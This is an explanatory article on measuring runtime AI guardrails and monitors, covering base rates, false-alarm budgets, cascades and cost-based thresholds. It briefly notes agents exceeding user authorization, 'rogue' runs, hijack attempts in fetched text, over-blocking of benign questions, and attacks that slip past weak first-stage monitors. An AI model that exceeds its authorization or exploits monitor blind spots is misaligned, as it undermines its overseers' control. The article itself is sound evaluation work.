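# How to tell whether a runtime AI guardrail works: base rates, alarm costs and test sets

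## What a runtime guardrail is and how its errors are counted

A runtime guardrail is software that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and acts when one of these items breaks a written policy. It works while the system is in use, unlike safety training, which happens before release. A guardrail that stops the item is called a filter, and one that only reports it is called a monitor. Items that break the policy are called violations, and all others are called benign.

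Some guardrails are lists of rules. Many are language models, such as Llama Guard, which takes in a prompt or an answer and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions guardrails check, describes toolkits like NeMo Guardrails, which run a set sequence of checks around each call to the model. The kind that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier whose input is the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model already computes while it writes.

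Models also decline requests on their own, and in a log these refusals can look the same as blocks by a guardrail. In the API for Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, both end with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* directs developers to a separate field that shows which classifier, if any, blocked the request. Counting refusals without checking that field combines the model's own refusals with the guardrail's blocks.

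### Where a guardrail can sit

The earliest thing a guardrail can check is the prompt. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a paper on a guardrail for Taiwanese usage, describes the usual arrangement: a classifier screens the prompt before the main model receives it, and the system blocks the request or issues a warning if the classifier flags it. This requires one check per request, but the classifier has to infer from the prompt what the answer would contain.

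A response filter checks the answer itself, and can do so before the answer is finished. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a guard that re-checks an answer after every sentence. It cut off 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically about 7% of the way in. At the same setting, it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers.

Some answers look harmless unless they are read with their prompts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate prompt and response classifiers with an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It scores the answer together with its prompt as the model writes. The first version needed about 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced.

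Models that reason before answering give a guardrail another text to check, the reasoning trace. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, and 14 of them did best on prompts and worst on traces. WildGuard, an open guard model, had an F1 score (defined below) of 86 out of 100 on prompts, 70 on final responses and 60 on traces, so a WildGuard score is ambiguous unless the report states which kind of text was checked.

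An agent is an AI system that runs commands and uses tools, so the natural item to check is each action before it runs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces the human who would otherwise approve each risky step. This mode has been the default on several paid plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, adds a monitor that can interrupt an action midway, for instance when costs rise, and an auditor that runs after the action and can prevent only the next one.

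### What follows a flag

Flagging an item means classifying it as a violation. What happens to a flagged item varies a lot, and so does the harm caused by an error.

The bluntest response to a flagged request is to block it, but Fable models mostly reroute it to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that flagged biology requests go to the less capable Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. If a request tries to extract the model's reasoning, no other model answers it. If the user has turned rerouting off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or pick another model.

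Claude Code uses most of the remaining options. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one guardrail scans the files and web pages that the agent fetches. If a text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the guardrail adds a warning and lets the text through. When the action classifier denies an action, it gives the reason and leaves the agent to find a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, a human has to step in; if no human is present, the process ends. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the agent first gets corrective feedback and a human is alerted once the retries run out. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, an agent that uses up its attempts fails the task, so repeated false alarms can lower its measured performance.

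Flags can also be invisible to the user. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe screens traffic first, and its flags only trigger a classifier that uses more compute. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the same product has two flag rates, about a hundredfold apart.

### From a score to a decision

Most guardrails compute a suspicion score and flag anything that scores above a threshold. Some use several thresholds. For example, *ElephantBroker* (2026), a runtime for agents, compares an intended action with known bad examples, then warns at a text-matching score of 5 and blocks at 8.

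One common way to choose the threshold starts from a false-positive budget, the share of benign items that the operator is willing to flag. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold as a quantile. The operator scores a set of benign items and sets the threshold at the score that only the budgeted share exceeds. With 900 benign items and a 5% budget, 45 can score above the threshold. Cutting the budget to 1% allows only nine, so the threshold rises and the guardrail misses some violations it used to flag. The quantile doesn't account for how much a missed violation should weigh against a false alarm.

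Suppose, then, that a guardrail judges 1,000 items, 100 of them violations, at a threshold that meets the 5% budget.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign items | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

All the basic rates come from these cells.

| Rate | Meaning | Here |
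|---|---|---|
| Base rate | violations among all items | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Detection rate (recall, true-positive rate) | flagged violations among all violations | 80/100 = 80% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | unflagged violations among all violations | 20/100 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | flagged benign items among all benign items | 45/900 = 5% |
| Precision | violations among flagged items | 80/125 = 64% |
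| Flag rate | flagged items among all items | 125/1,000 = 12.5% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions among all items | 935/1,000 = 93.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 0.71 |

Accuracy can make a guardrail look better than it is, since one that never flags anything would score 90% here. That guardrail would get an F1 of zero, but F1 leaves out the 855 benign items that passed, and it depends on the mix of items. Violations make up 57% of the prompts in TRACE and 7.18% of the data behind TWGuard. If the guardrail in the table kept its detection rate of 80% and false-positive rate of 5%, its F1 would be 0.87 on the first mix and 0.65 on the second. Detection rate and false-positive rate don't depend on the mix because each uses only one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as violations get rarer.

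Whether an item counts as a violation or as benign is a policy decision. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on out-of-scope content and a false negative as in-scope content that the classifier missed. It also describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but that the company blocks anyway. Counting those requests as violations would lower the false-positive rate without any change to the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. By any standard of harm that is a false positive, and Anthropic itself counts such blocks that way. But Anthropic had deliberately launched with almost all biology blocked, so under that rule the classifier was right to flag the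 question. An August revision cut biology reroutings by about 85% in the company's tests, but that drop in the flag rate doesn't show whether detection fell too.

Guards with a third label have the same problem. Chu and colleagues note that Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial". Someone has to decide which column those items go in before building the table.

### Ranking: AUROC

The table describes results at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes results across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random benign item, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

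The table narrows the AUROC to between 0.76 and 0.99 but does not give its exact value. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a violation and a benign item. In 80 × 855 pairs (76%), the violation scores above the threshold and the benign item below it, so their order is right. In 20 × 45 pairs (1%), the order is wrong. In the remaining 23%, both items are on the same side of the threshold, so the table does not show which scored higher.

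Deriving the table from an AUROC is no easier. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) notes that an operator "does not deploy an AUROC". One of Gao's monitors for agents reached an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt when its threshold was fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget. That is a small sample (Gao had wanted at least forty), but even a monitor with a true detection rate of 10% would miss all 38 only about once in fifty tries. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC is based on ranking single attempts, while the budget applied to groups of ten.

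*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example from an ordinary comparison of guard models. It tested them on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 90.5 on AUPRC, a ranking measure like AUROC but built from precision and detection rate, while the paper's own LLaDA-Guard scored 84.5. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, LLaDA-Guard came out ahead, with an F1 score of 78 to Qwen3Guard's 69. A threshold fitted to Qwen3Guard might well have reversed the order again.

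### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on guardrails use the word "calibration" for two different things, sometimes on the same page.

In one sense, scores are calibrated if they match true probabilities, so that eight in ten of the items that score 0.8 are violations. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, evaluators sort the guard's decisions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and average the gaps, weighting by bin size. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applied this measure to guard models, and Lek and colleagues report an error of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard.

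In the other sense, to calibrate a guardrail is to set its threshold so that it meets a budget. When Cunningham and colleagues say that they calibrated their classifiers to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, this is what they mean. (WildChat is not purely benign, so strictly they were budgeting the flag rate.)

Good ranking and good calibration don't imply each other. Halving every score of a calibrated guardrail makes its probabilities wrong, but a threshold refitted to the same budget flags exactly the same items. If every item in the example above scored 0.10, which is the base rate, the calibration error would be zero, but the guardrail would be useless because its scores couldn't separate the items it should flag from the rest.

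A false-positive budget requires scores with some spread. If many benign items tie with the violations at the top score, no threshold can separate them. Na's guard had a calibration error of 4.3%. The rival guard, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, gave 99.8% of its scores as zero or one, and at a 1% false-positive budget it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

### One rate per what?

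A rate also needs a unit. The thousand items in the example could be messages, exchanges, actions, whole sessions or users, and the same guardrail has a different false-positive rate for each.

If a benign task goes through n independent checks, each with probability p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n (Gao). At 5% per check, that chance is 22.6% for a task with five checks, 40.1% with ten, and 64.2% with twenty. Real checks are rarely independent, and without that assumption the task-level rate could be anywhere from p to n times p, capped at 100%. The chance of detecting a violation grows in the same way when it spans several messages, though a guard that misses the first message for a systematic reason will probably miss the rest.

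Running several detectors on one item has a similar effect. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which concerns fraud against agents that spend money, seven detectors each set to a 10% budget together sent 47% of cases to review. Independent detectors would have sent 52%, so their flags overlapped a little. The benchmark instead fits the budget to the combined score.

What counts as one action is a convention. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of linked shell commands as a single action, and file reads and edits inside the project folder never reach it. An error rate per action taken is therefore different from an error rate per action the classifier judged.

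Published figures mix these units. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at the June 2026 launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover many more topics. If a session held fifty requests and flags fell independently, a rate of 0.1% per request would put at least one flag in 4.9% of sessions. For another Fable 5 safeguard, against using the model to develop competitors, Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic estimate that it affects about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The traffic figure alone would not show that nearly all of the effect falls on a few customers.

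Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with 0.38% for the previous generation, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries flagged during a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on live traffic and the engineers recorded the decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues also list a production figure for their own rebuild of the older design, 0.073% of queries. The improvement is about a third against that figure, compared with more than sevenfold against the 0.38%.

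To calculate any of these rates except the flag rate, someone has to know which items are violations. A labelled benchmark provides that information, but its items may look nothing like real use, and live traffic is almost entirely unlabelled. The two kinds of test therefore support different claims about a guardrail.

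## What Bayes' rule says about alarms when violations are rare

To predict what share of a guardrail's alarms will be real in live use, an operator needs to know how common violations are, as well as the guardrail's detection rate and false-positive rate. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, relates that share to these three rates.

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Flagged violations make up a share b × d of all items, and flagged benign items make up (1 − b) × f. Dividing the first share by the sum of both gives precision:

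precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The rule is easier to use in your head when it is written as odds:

odds that a flagged item is a violation = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The term b / (1 − b) is the odds that an item is a violation before the guardrail judges it. The likelihood ratio, d / f, is how many times more likely the guardrail is to flag a violation than a benign item. In the thousand-item example above, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 80/5 = 16. The odds that a flagged item is a violation are therefore 16 to 9, which is the 64% in the table.

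Violations in that example were common, at one item in ten. With rarer violations and a detection rate of 90%, precision looks like this:

| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

If 1 in 1,000 items is a violation, a guardrail that catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of benign items will produce about eleven false flags in every twelve. Catching every violation would raise precision, the share of flags that are correct, only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

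An alarm is as likely to be real as false when b × d equals (1 − b) × f. When violations are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so the false-positive rate has to be about the base rate times the detection rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and 90% detection, that is nine false alarms per million benign items. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, an evaluator would need to test about 330,000 benign items without a single false alarm.

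Some monitors can't come close to this at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes one that gave its maximum score to about a quarter of benign agent runs, so any threshold that flags anything flags at least those runs. If 1 run in 1,000 were a violation, the monitor's precision would be at most 0.4%.

### Axelsson's argument

Computer security had this problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied Bayes' rule to intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive test by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the condition is.

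Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations. It writes 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

If the detector catches every intrusion and flags only 1 in 100,000 benign events, the officer gets two real alarms and one false one a day, a precision of 66%. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. If the site accepted 100 false alarms a day, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance much more than its ability to recognize intrusions.

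By the same calculation, an event that raises no alarm is almost certainly benign. This doesn't show that the detector works, because 99.998% of events are benign and the same would be true with the detector switched off.

In the 1999 paper, Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of intrusions. An expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared that target with published test results. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best of those that look for known attack patterns came close to the target, but the tests relied partly on simulated traffic, and detection fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. For the systems that missed the target, Axelsson estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would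 be real.

Axelsson admitted that the base rate was subjective. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be low enough. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is therefore specific to the imagined site. His method carries over to guardrails, where the acceptable false-positive rate should also be set by how many violations there are to find.

Erbacher (2022) repeated the calculation with published figures in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. A network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011 would handle about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, a rate Erbacher considers close to the best available, it would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can review twelve alerts an hour, so each shift would need about 36,900 analysts.

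The number is so high largely because the calculation treats each flagged packet as a separate alarm for a human, and nobody would run a detector that way. Erbacher concedes that counting by session is less of a problem. If the same error rate applied to sessions of a hundred packets each, about 370 analysts per shift would be enough, which is still far more than most organizations could hire. Erbacher also cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about fourteen an hour. The calculation is better read as a measure of how far laboratory detectors were from being usable than as a staffing forecast.

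Erbacher's more lasting complaint is that papers use "false alarm rate" to mean different things. Some use it for the share of benign items flagged, some for the share of alarms that are false, and some for the miss rate. For a guardrail with 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the three rates are 1%, 92% and 10%. In a 2000 article, Axelsson defines the term as the share of benign items flagged, but also writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, meaning the share of alarms that are false.

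### Base rates that benchmarks assume

Researchers know about the base-rate fallacy but still commit it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the fallacy in 10% of them. In a survey of the papers' authors, 77% of respondents agreed that it was frequent in the field.

Guardrail papers have begun to report precision at a stated base rate, which helps only if that rate is plausible. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go beyond their instructions, reports a monitor with 95.4% detection and a 5.6% false-positive rate, and calculates a precision of 60% at what it calls realistic base rates. The base rate it uses is 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in its own test set. If 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, the same monitor's precision would be 1.7%.

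*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour by a model, uses a base rate of 8%. That is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, and the paper acknowledges that it isn't the rate at which models misbehave.

The odds form avoids some of this because the likelihood ratio doesn't contain the base rate. A rule-based guard in *StepShield* flagged 86% of rogue runs and 78% of benign ones. Its ratio is 1.1, so its flags carry almost no information at any base rate. The monitor with 95.4% detection has a ratio of 17, which a reader can multiply by whatever prior odds seem right.

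Pramod and colleagues don't report precision or F1, reasoning that the base rate in a benchmark is far higher than any in deployment. Instead, they report the detection rate at a false-positive budget of 10%. This makes monitors comparable, but a 10% budget would be useless for most alarms that a person reviews. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a monitor that caught every violation would have a precision of about 1%.

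### What a flag rate reveals

An operator can measure the flag rate without labels. It equals b × d + (1 − b) × f, which is also the denominator in the formula for precision. Precision is therefore b × d divided by the flag rate, and since d can't exceed 1, precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on live queries. If 1 query in 100,000 were a violation, ten million queries would contain 100 violations and produce 5,000 flags. Even if the classifier caught every violation, 4,900 of those flags would be false, so precision could be at most 2%. The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and a different one would change the result.

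If violations were instead more common than flags, the guardrail could not catch them all. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a guardrail that flags 0.05% of queries can catch at most half of the violations.

A low flag rate is good evidence that few benign users are affected. When violations are rare, nearly all flags are false, so the flag rate almost equals the false-positive rate. If 1 query in 100,000 is a violation, a flag rate of 0.05% means the false-positive rate is between 0.049% and 0.05%. But a low flag rate is no evidence that the guardrail catches violations, since flagging 1 query in 2,000 at random would also produce a rate of 0.05%.

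### How errors add up over a session

Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 checked actions is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. To keep that chance to 5%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.026%, one sixteenth of the measured rate.

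Correlation changes how false alarms are spread across sessions, but the average stays at 0.8 per 200-action session. If false alarms always came in runs of four, because the agent kept trying variants of a command that the classifier misjudges, only about 18% of sessions would have any.

Those sessions would be worse, however. If errors were independent, false alarms alone would reach auto mode's limit of three denials in a row in about 1 session in 80,000. If errors came in runs of four, false alarms would reach it in nearly all of the 18%. An evaluator can't distinguish the two cases from an error rate per action, and so has to look at whole sessions.

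In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count a benign sequence as a false alarm if the monitor flags any step of it, and they choose the threshold so that the share of benign sequences flagged stays within the false-alarm budget. The data already reflect any correlation between steps, so they don't have to assume that steps are independent. Their simpler method requires at least 999 benign sequences for a budget of 0.1%, and with exactly 999, none may trigger an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee holds only while live traffic resembles the sequences used to set the threshold.

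### Two stages

Cascades, such as the probe and classifier described earlier, are the usual way to get a low false-positive rate without running a compute-intensive classifier on everything. The second stage runs only on items the first stage flags, and the cascade flags an item only if both stages do.

Auto mode works like this. Anthropic reports that the first stage flags 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of real "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized. For the two stages together the figures are 0.4% and 17%. (The miss rates come from only 52 actions.) If 1 action in 1,000 were a violation, a million actions would go through the cascade as follows:

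| | Violations | Benign actions | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter stage one | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Go on to stage two | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| Blocked | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |

Each stage multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, about 11 for stage one and 19 for stage two. The 17% assumes that the base rate of 1 in 1,000 is per action. If instead 1 *session* in 1,000 contained a single violation among 200 actions, the base rate per action would be 1 in 200,000, and precision would be 0.1%.

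Stage two's false-positive rate of 4.7% applies only to benign actions that stage one had already flagged. Its rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower. Multiplying two classifiers' separate false-positive rates on all traffic therefore tends to underestimate the false-positive rate of a cascade. If each classifier flags 5% of benign items, the cascade would flag 0.25% if their errors were independent and 5% if they always made the same errors.

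Ideally, the stages would agree about violations and make unrelated mistakes on benign items. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result is evidence about combining scores to catch violations, but it doesn't show how often the probe and the classifier would raise the same false alarm.

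The second stage cannot catch attacks that the first stage doesn't forward to it. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on attacks against websites, with a model called Jev as the second stage and 20% of traffic forwarded to it. For one family of attacks absent from the training data, Jev alone caught 99%. The cascade caught 19% with a weak first stage based on short character sequences, and 79% with a stronger language model as the first stage. These cascades had thresholds set for the same 5% false-positive budget, so a false-positive rate would not have revealed the difference.

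The second stage also needs its own threshold, because violations are more common among the items it receives, as the table shows. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a layered defence for agents' tool calls, points out that a threshold chosen for all traffic can do worse on a subset where violations are concentrated than giving every item the same verdict. If 95% of the forwarded items were violations, blocking all of them would be right 95% of the time.

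### When a false alarm costs little

A guardrail with a precision of 2% can still be useful, depending on what its flags trigger. In the auto mode example, 99% of what stage one flags is benign, and each of those errors leads to one more classifier call. Anthropic similarly argues that when a final block is a false positive, the result is usually a single retry.

The total burden of false alarms is their number times the burden each one imposes, and when violations are rare, that number hardly depends on the base rate. Ten million benign requests at a false-positive rate of 0.05% produce 5,000 false alarms, whether there are ten violations alongside them or a thousand. Precision would differ greatly between those two cases, but benign users would notice no difference.

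But how little an examination must cost depends on the volume of requests. *Escalate or Close* estimates that screening ten million requests a day with Jev would cost about $93,000 a year. With a 1% false-positive budget, examining the flagged requests would cost more than the screening itself once each examination costs more than $0.003. At $1 each, the examinations would cost $36.5 million a year.

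Human review takes more effort than that, and precision itself starts to matter because it determines what the reviewer learns to expect. Erbacher objects that nobody has validated the common reply that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Axelsson believed that an officer would start ignoring alarms if most were false, even with time to investigate every one, but had no computer security experiments to support this. Studies from other fields, discussed below, test that belief more directly.

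Another reply is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long to wait before acting on a signal about a user. In its simulations, a simplified version of that policy did better than acting after a fixed number of strikes. Bayes' rule shows why waiting can work. With 90% detection, a 1% false-positive rate and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, one flag makes a violation 8% likely, and a second, independent flag makes it 89% likely. Two flags on near-identical messages aren't independent, so the second would add much less evidence. Waiting doesn't help when the first violation does the damage, such as when an agent sends out confidential data.

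Bayes' rule can't supply the base rate, and neither can labelling only the flagged items. If the guardrail flags 0.05% of items and reviewers find that 2% of those flags are real, it catches one violation per 100,000 items. That could be every violation, or only a tenth of them if the true rate is one per 10,000. Bayes' rule also can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each violation caught. The cascade above blocks about five benign actions for every violation it stops, which is a precision of 17%. At that precision, five retries may be acceptable to prevent the deletion of a colleague's work, but suspending five innocent users to stop one offender probably isn't.

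## What decision theory says about thresholds and a guardrail's worth

Whether five blocked benign actions are an acceptable price for stopping one violation depends on what each kind of error costs. Decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty, combines those costs with the base rate and the guardrail's error rates. Let m be the cost of a miss and a the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per item is then

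expected cost = b × (1 − d) × m + (1 − b) × f × a

The first term is the cost of misses and the second is the cost of false alarms. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2006) uses this formula for classifiers of any kind. By convention, the formula sets the cost of a correct decision at zero. If stopping a violation costs the operator something, that amount is subtracted from m. Costs can be in dollars, minutes or any other unit, because they affect the choice between guardrails only through their ratio, m / a.

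Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them violations, and its operator can choose among three guardrails.

| Guardrail | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detects 90%, flags 1% of benign items | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| B: detects 60%, flags 0.05% of benign items | 60 | 40 | 500 |
| C: never flags anything | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A catches 30 more violations than B but raises 9,499 more false alarms, so it is worth more than B only if a miss is more than about 317 times as bad as a false alarm. B is worth more than C if a miss is more than about 8.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and below that ratio the operator is better off with no guardrail. Flagging everything would catch the ten violations A misses but raise 989,901 more false alarms than A, so it is the best choice only if a miss is more than about 99,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

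If a false alarm means a ten-second retry, 317 of them waste about 53 minutes, and many violations are worse than that. But the formula gives the ten-thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, which will be wrong if reviewers stop paying attention.

### When to flag an item

The same reasoning gives a rule for single items. If an item has probability p of being a violation, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × m, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a. Flagging is cheaper when the odds p / (1 − p) exceed a / m. By Bayes' rule, those odds are b / (1 − b) times the likelihood ratio of the item's score, meaning how many times more common that score is among violations than among benign items. So the rule is

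flag if likelihood ratio > (a / m) × (1 − b) / b

In the example, (1 − b) / b is 9,999. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any item whose score is at least ten times as common among violations as among other items. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the score has to be at least a hundred times as common.

For calibrated scores, the rule simplifies to flagging when p exceeds a / (a + m). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its optimal-threshold theorem. A cost ratio (m/a) of 9 puts the threshold at 10%, and a ratio of 999 puts it at 0.1%. A threshold of 0.5, the default in many guard models, is right only if both errors cost the same.

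The rule concerns the least suspicious item that still gets flagged, and flags near the threshold can be less precise than the guardrail's flags overall. Suppose A and B are the same guardrail at two thresholds. At A's threshold, one flag in 112 is a violation, but among the extra flags added by moving from B's threshold to A's, only one in 318 is.

A fixed false-positive budget does not change with the base rate. If violations became ten times as common, A would be better than B above a cost ratio of 32 instead of 317. An operator whose ratio is 100 should then switch from B to A, but a budget of 0.05% would rule out A.

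### When reviewers can only handle so many flags

So far, every flag has led to action. Suppose instead that reviewers have to confirm each flag and have time for only 1,000. A raises 10,089 flags, and a random 1,000 of those would contain about nine violations. B raises 560, so reviewers can check them all and find 60 violations. B is now better at any cost ratio, including those above 317. A would find more violations only if reviewers could handle more than about 6,700 flags.

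It helps to review the highest-scoring items first. If A and B are one guardrail at two thresholds, reviewers will then find B's 60 violations in the first 560 flags, and probably one or two more in the next 440. With limited capacity, the best threshold is therefore the stricter of the one that the costs imply and the one that just fills the reviewers' time. When capacity sets the limit, the cost ratio no longer affects the choice, and the better guardrail is the one with more violations among its top 1,000 items. Flores and colleagues accordingly recommend different measures for fixed quotas and for decisions that an operator can make independently.

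Hospitals have the same problem with intensive care beds. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculated how much a limit such as three free beds reduces the benefit of a model that selects patients. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of the benefit, but with a higher penalty for false positives. The equivalent for a guardrail would be to call in extra reviewers only for the highest scores.

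### Why accuracy, F1 and AUROC don't measure worth

The usual metrics rank the three guardrails without accounting for costs. Half the examples in the balanced test are violations, and "in use" means the million exchanges above.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, balanced test | Accuracy in use | F1, balanced test | F1 in use | Best if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.5% | 99.00% | 0.94 | 0.02 | 317 to 99,000 false alarms |
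| B | 80.0% | 99.95% | 0.75 | 0.18 | 8.3 to 317 false alarms |
| C | 50.0% | 99.99% | 0 | 0 | under 8.3 false alarms |

Accuracy ranks A first on the balanced test but last in use, where C ranks first by doing nothing. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* described this weakness long before guard models existed. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy is the special case of expected cost in which both kinds of error cost the same. They also found that accuracy is still popular. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and at two of the conferences more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy.

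F1 also implies a cost ratio. It equals twice the number of violations caught, divided by the number of violations plus the number of flags. Flagging one more item with probability p of being a violation adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.89, this means flagging items that are at least 44% likely to be violations, as if a miss were 1.25 times as bad as a false alarm. At an F1 of 0.18, the implied ratio is about 10. Tuning a guardrail for F1 therefore sets a cost ratio that depends on the guardrail's performance, not on the harm a violation does.

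On a test set with many violations, a guardrail that flags everything can get a high F1. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge records of agents' behaviour, 52.7% of them unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690, higher than that of several models that can tell safe records from unsafe ones. The model o3-mini, which correctly passed 97% of the safe records, scored 0.702.

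*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with nearly equal F1 scores but very different detection rates. On harmful requests, the paper's guard model had an F1 score of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted with the same policy, had 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe items, the guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The guard is therefore the better choice at that limit for any cost ratio, but this doesn't settle which is better at stricter limits. In the example above, a 5% rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms, a hundred times as many as B raises.

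If A and B give only yes-or-no verdicts, their AUROCs equal their balanced accuracies, 0.945 and 0.80, so AUROC ranks A first whatever the costs. If they give graded scores, AUROC also covers thresholds that flag a fifth of benign traffic, which hardly any operator would use. Drummond and Holte quote the statisticians Adams and Hand, who call a summary over the whole range "worthless" when two classifiers are each better over part of it and the operator knows which part applies.

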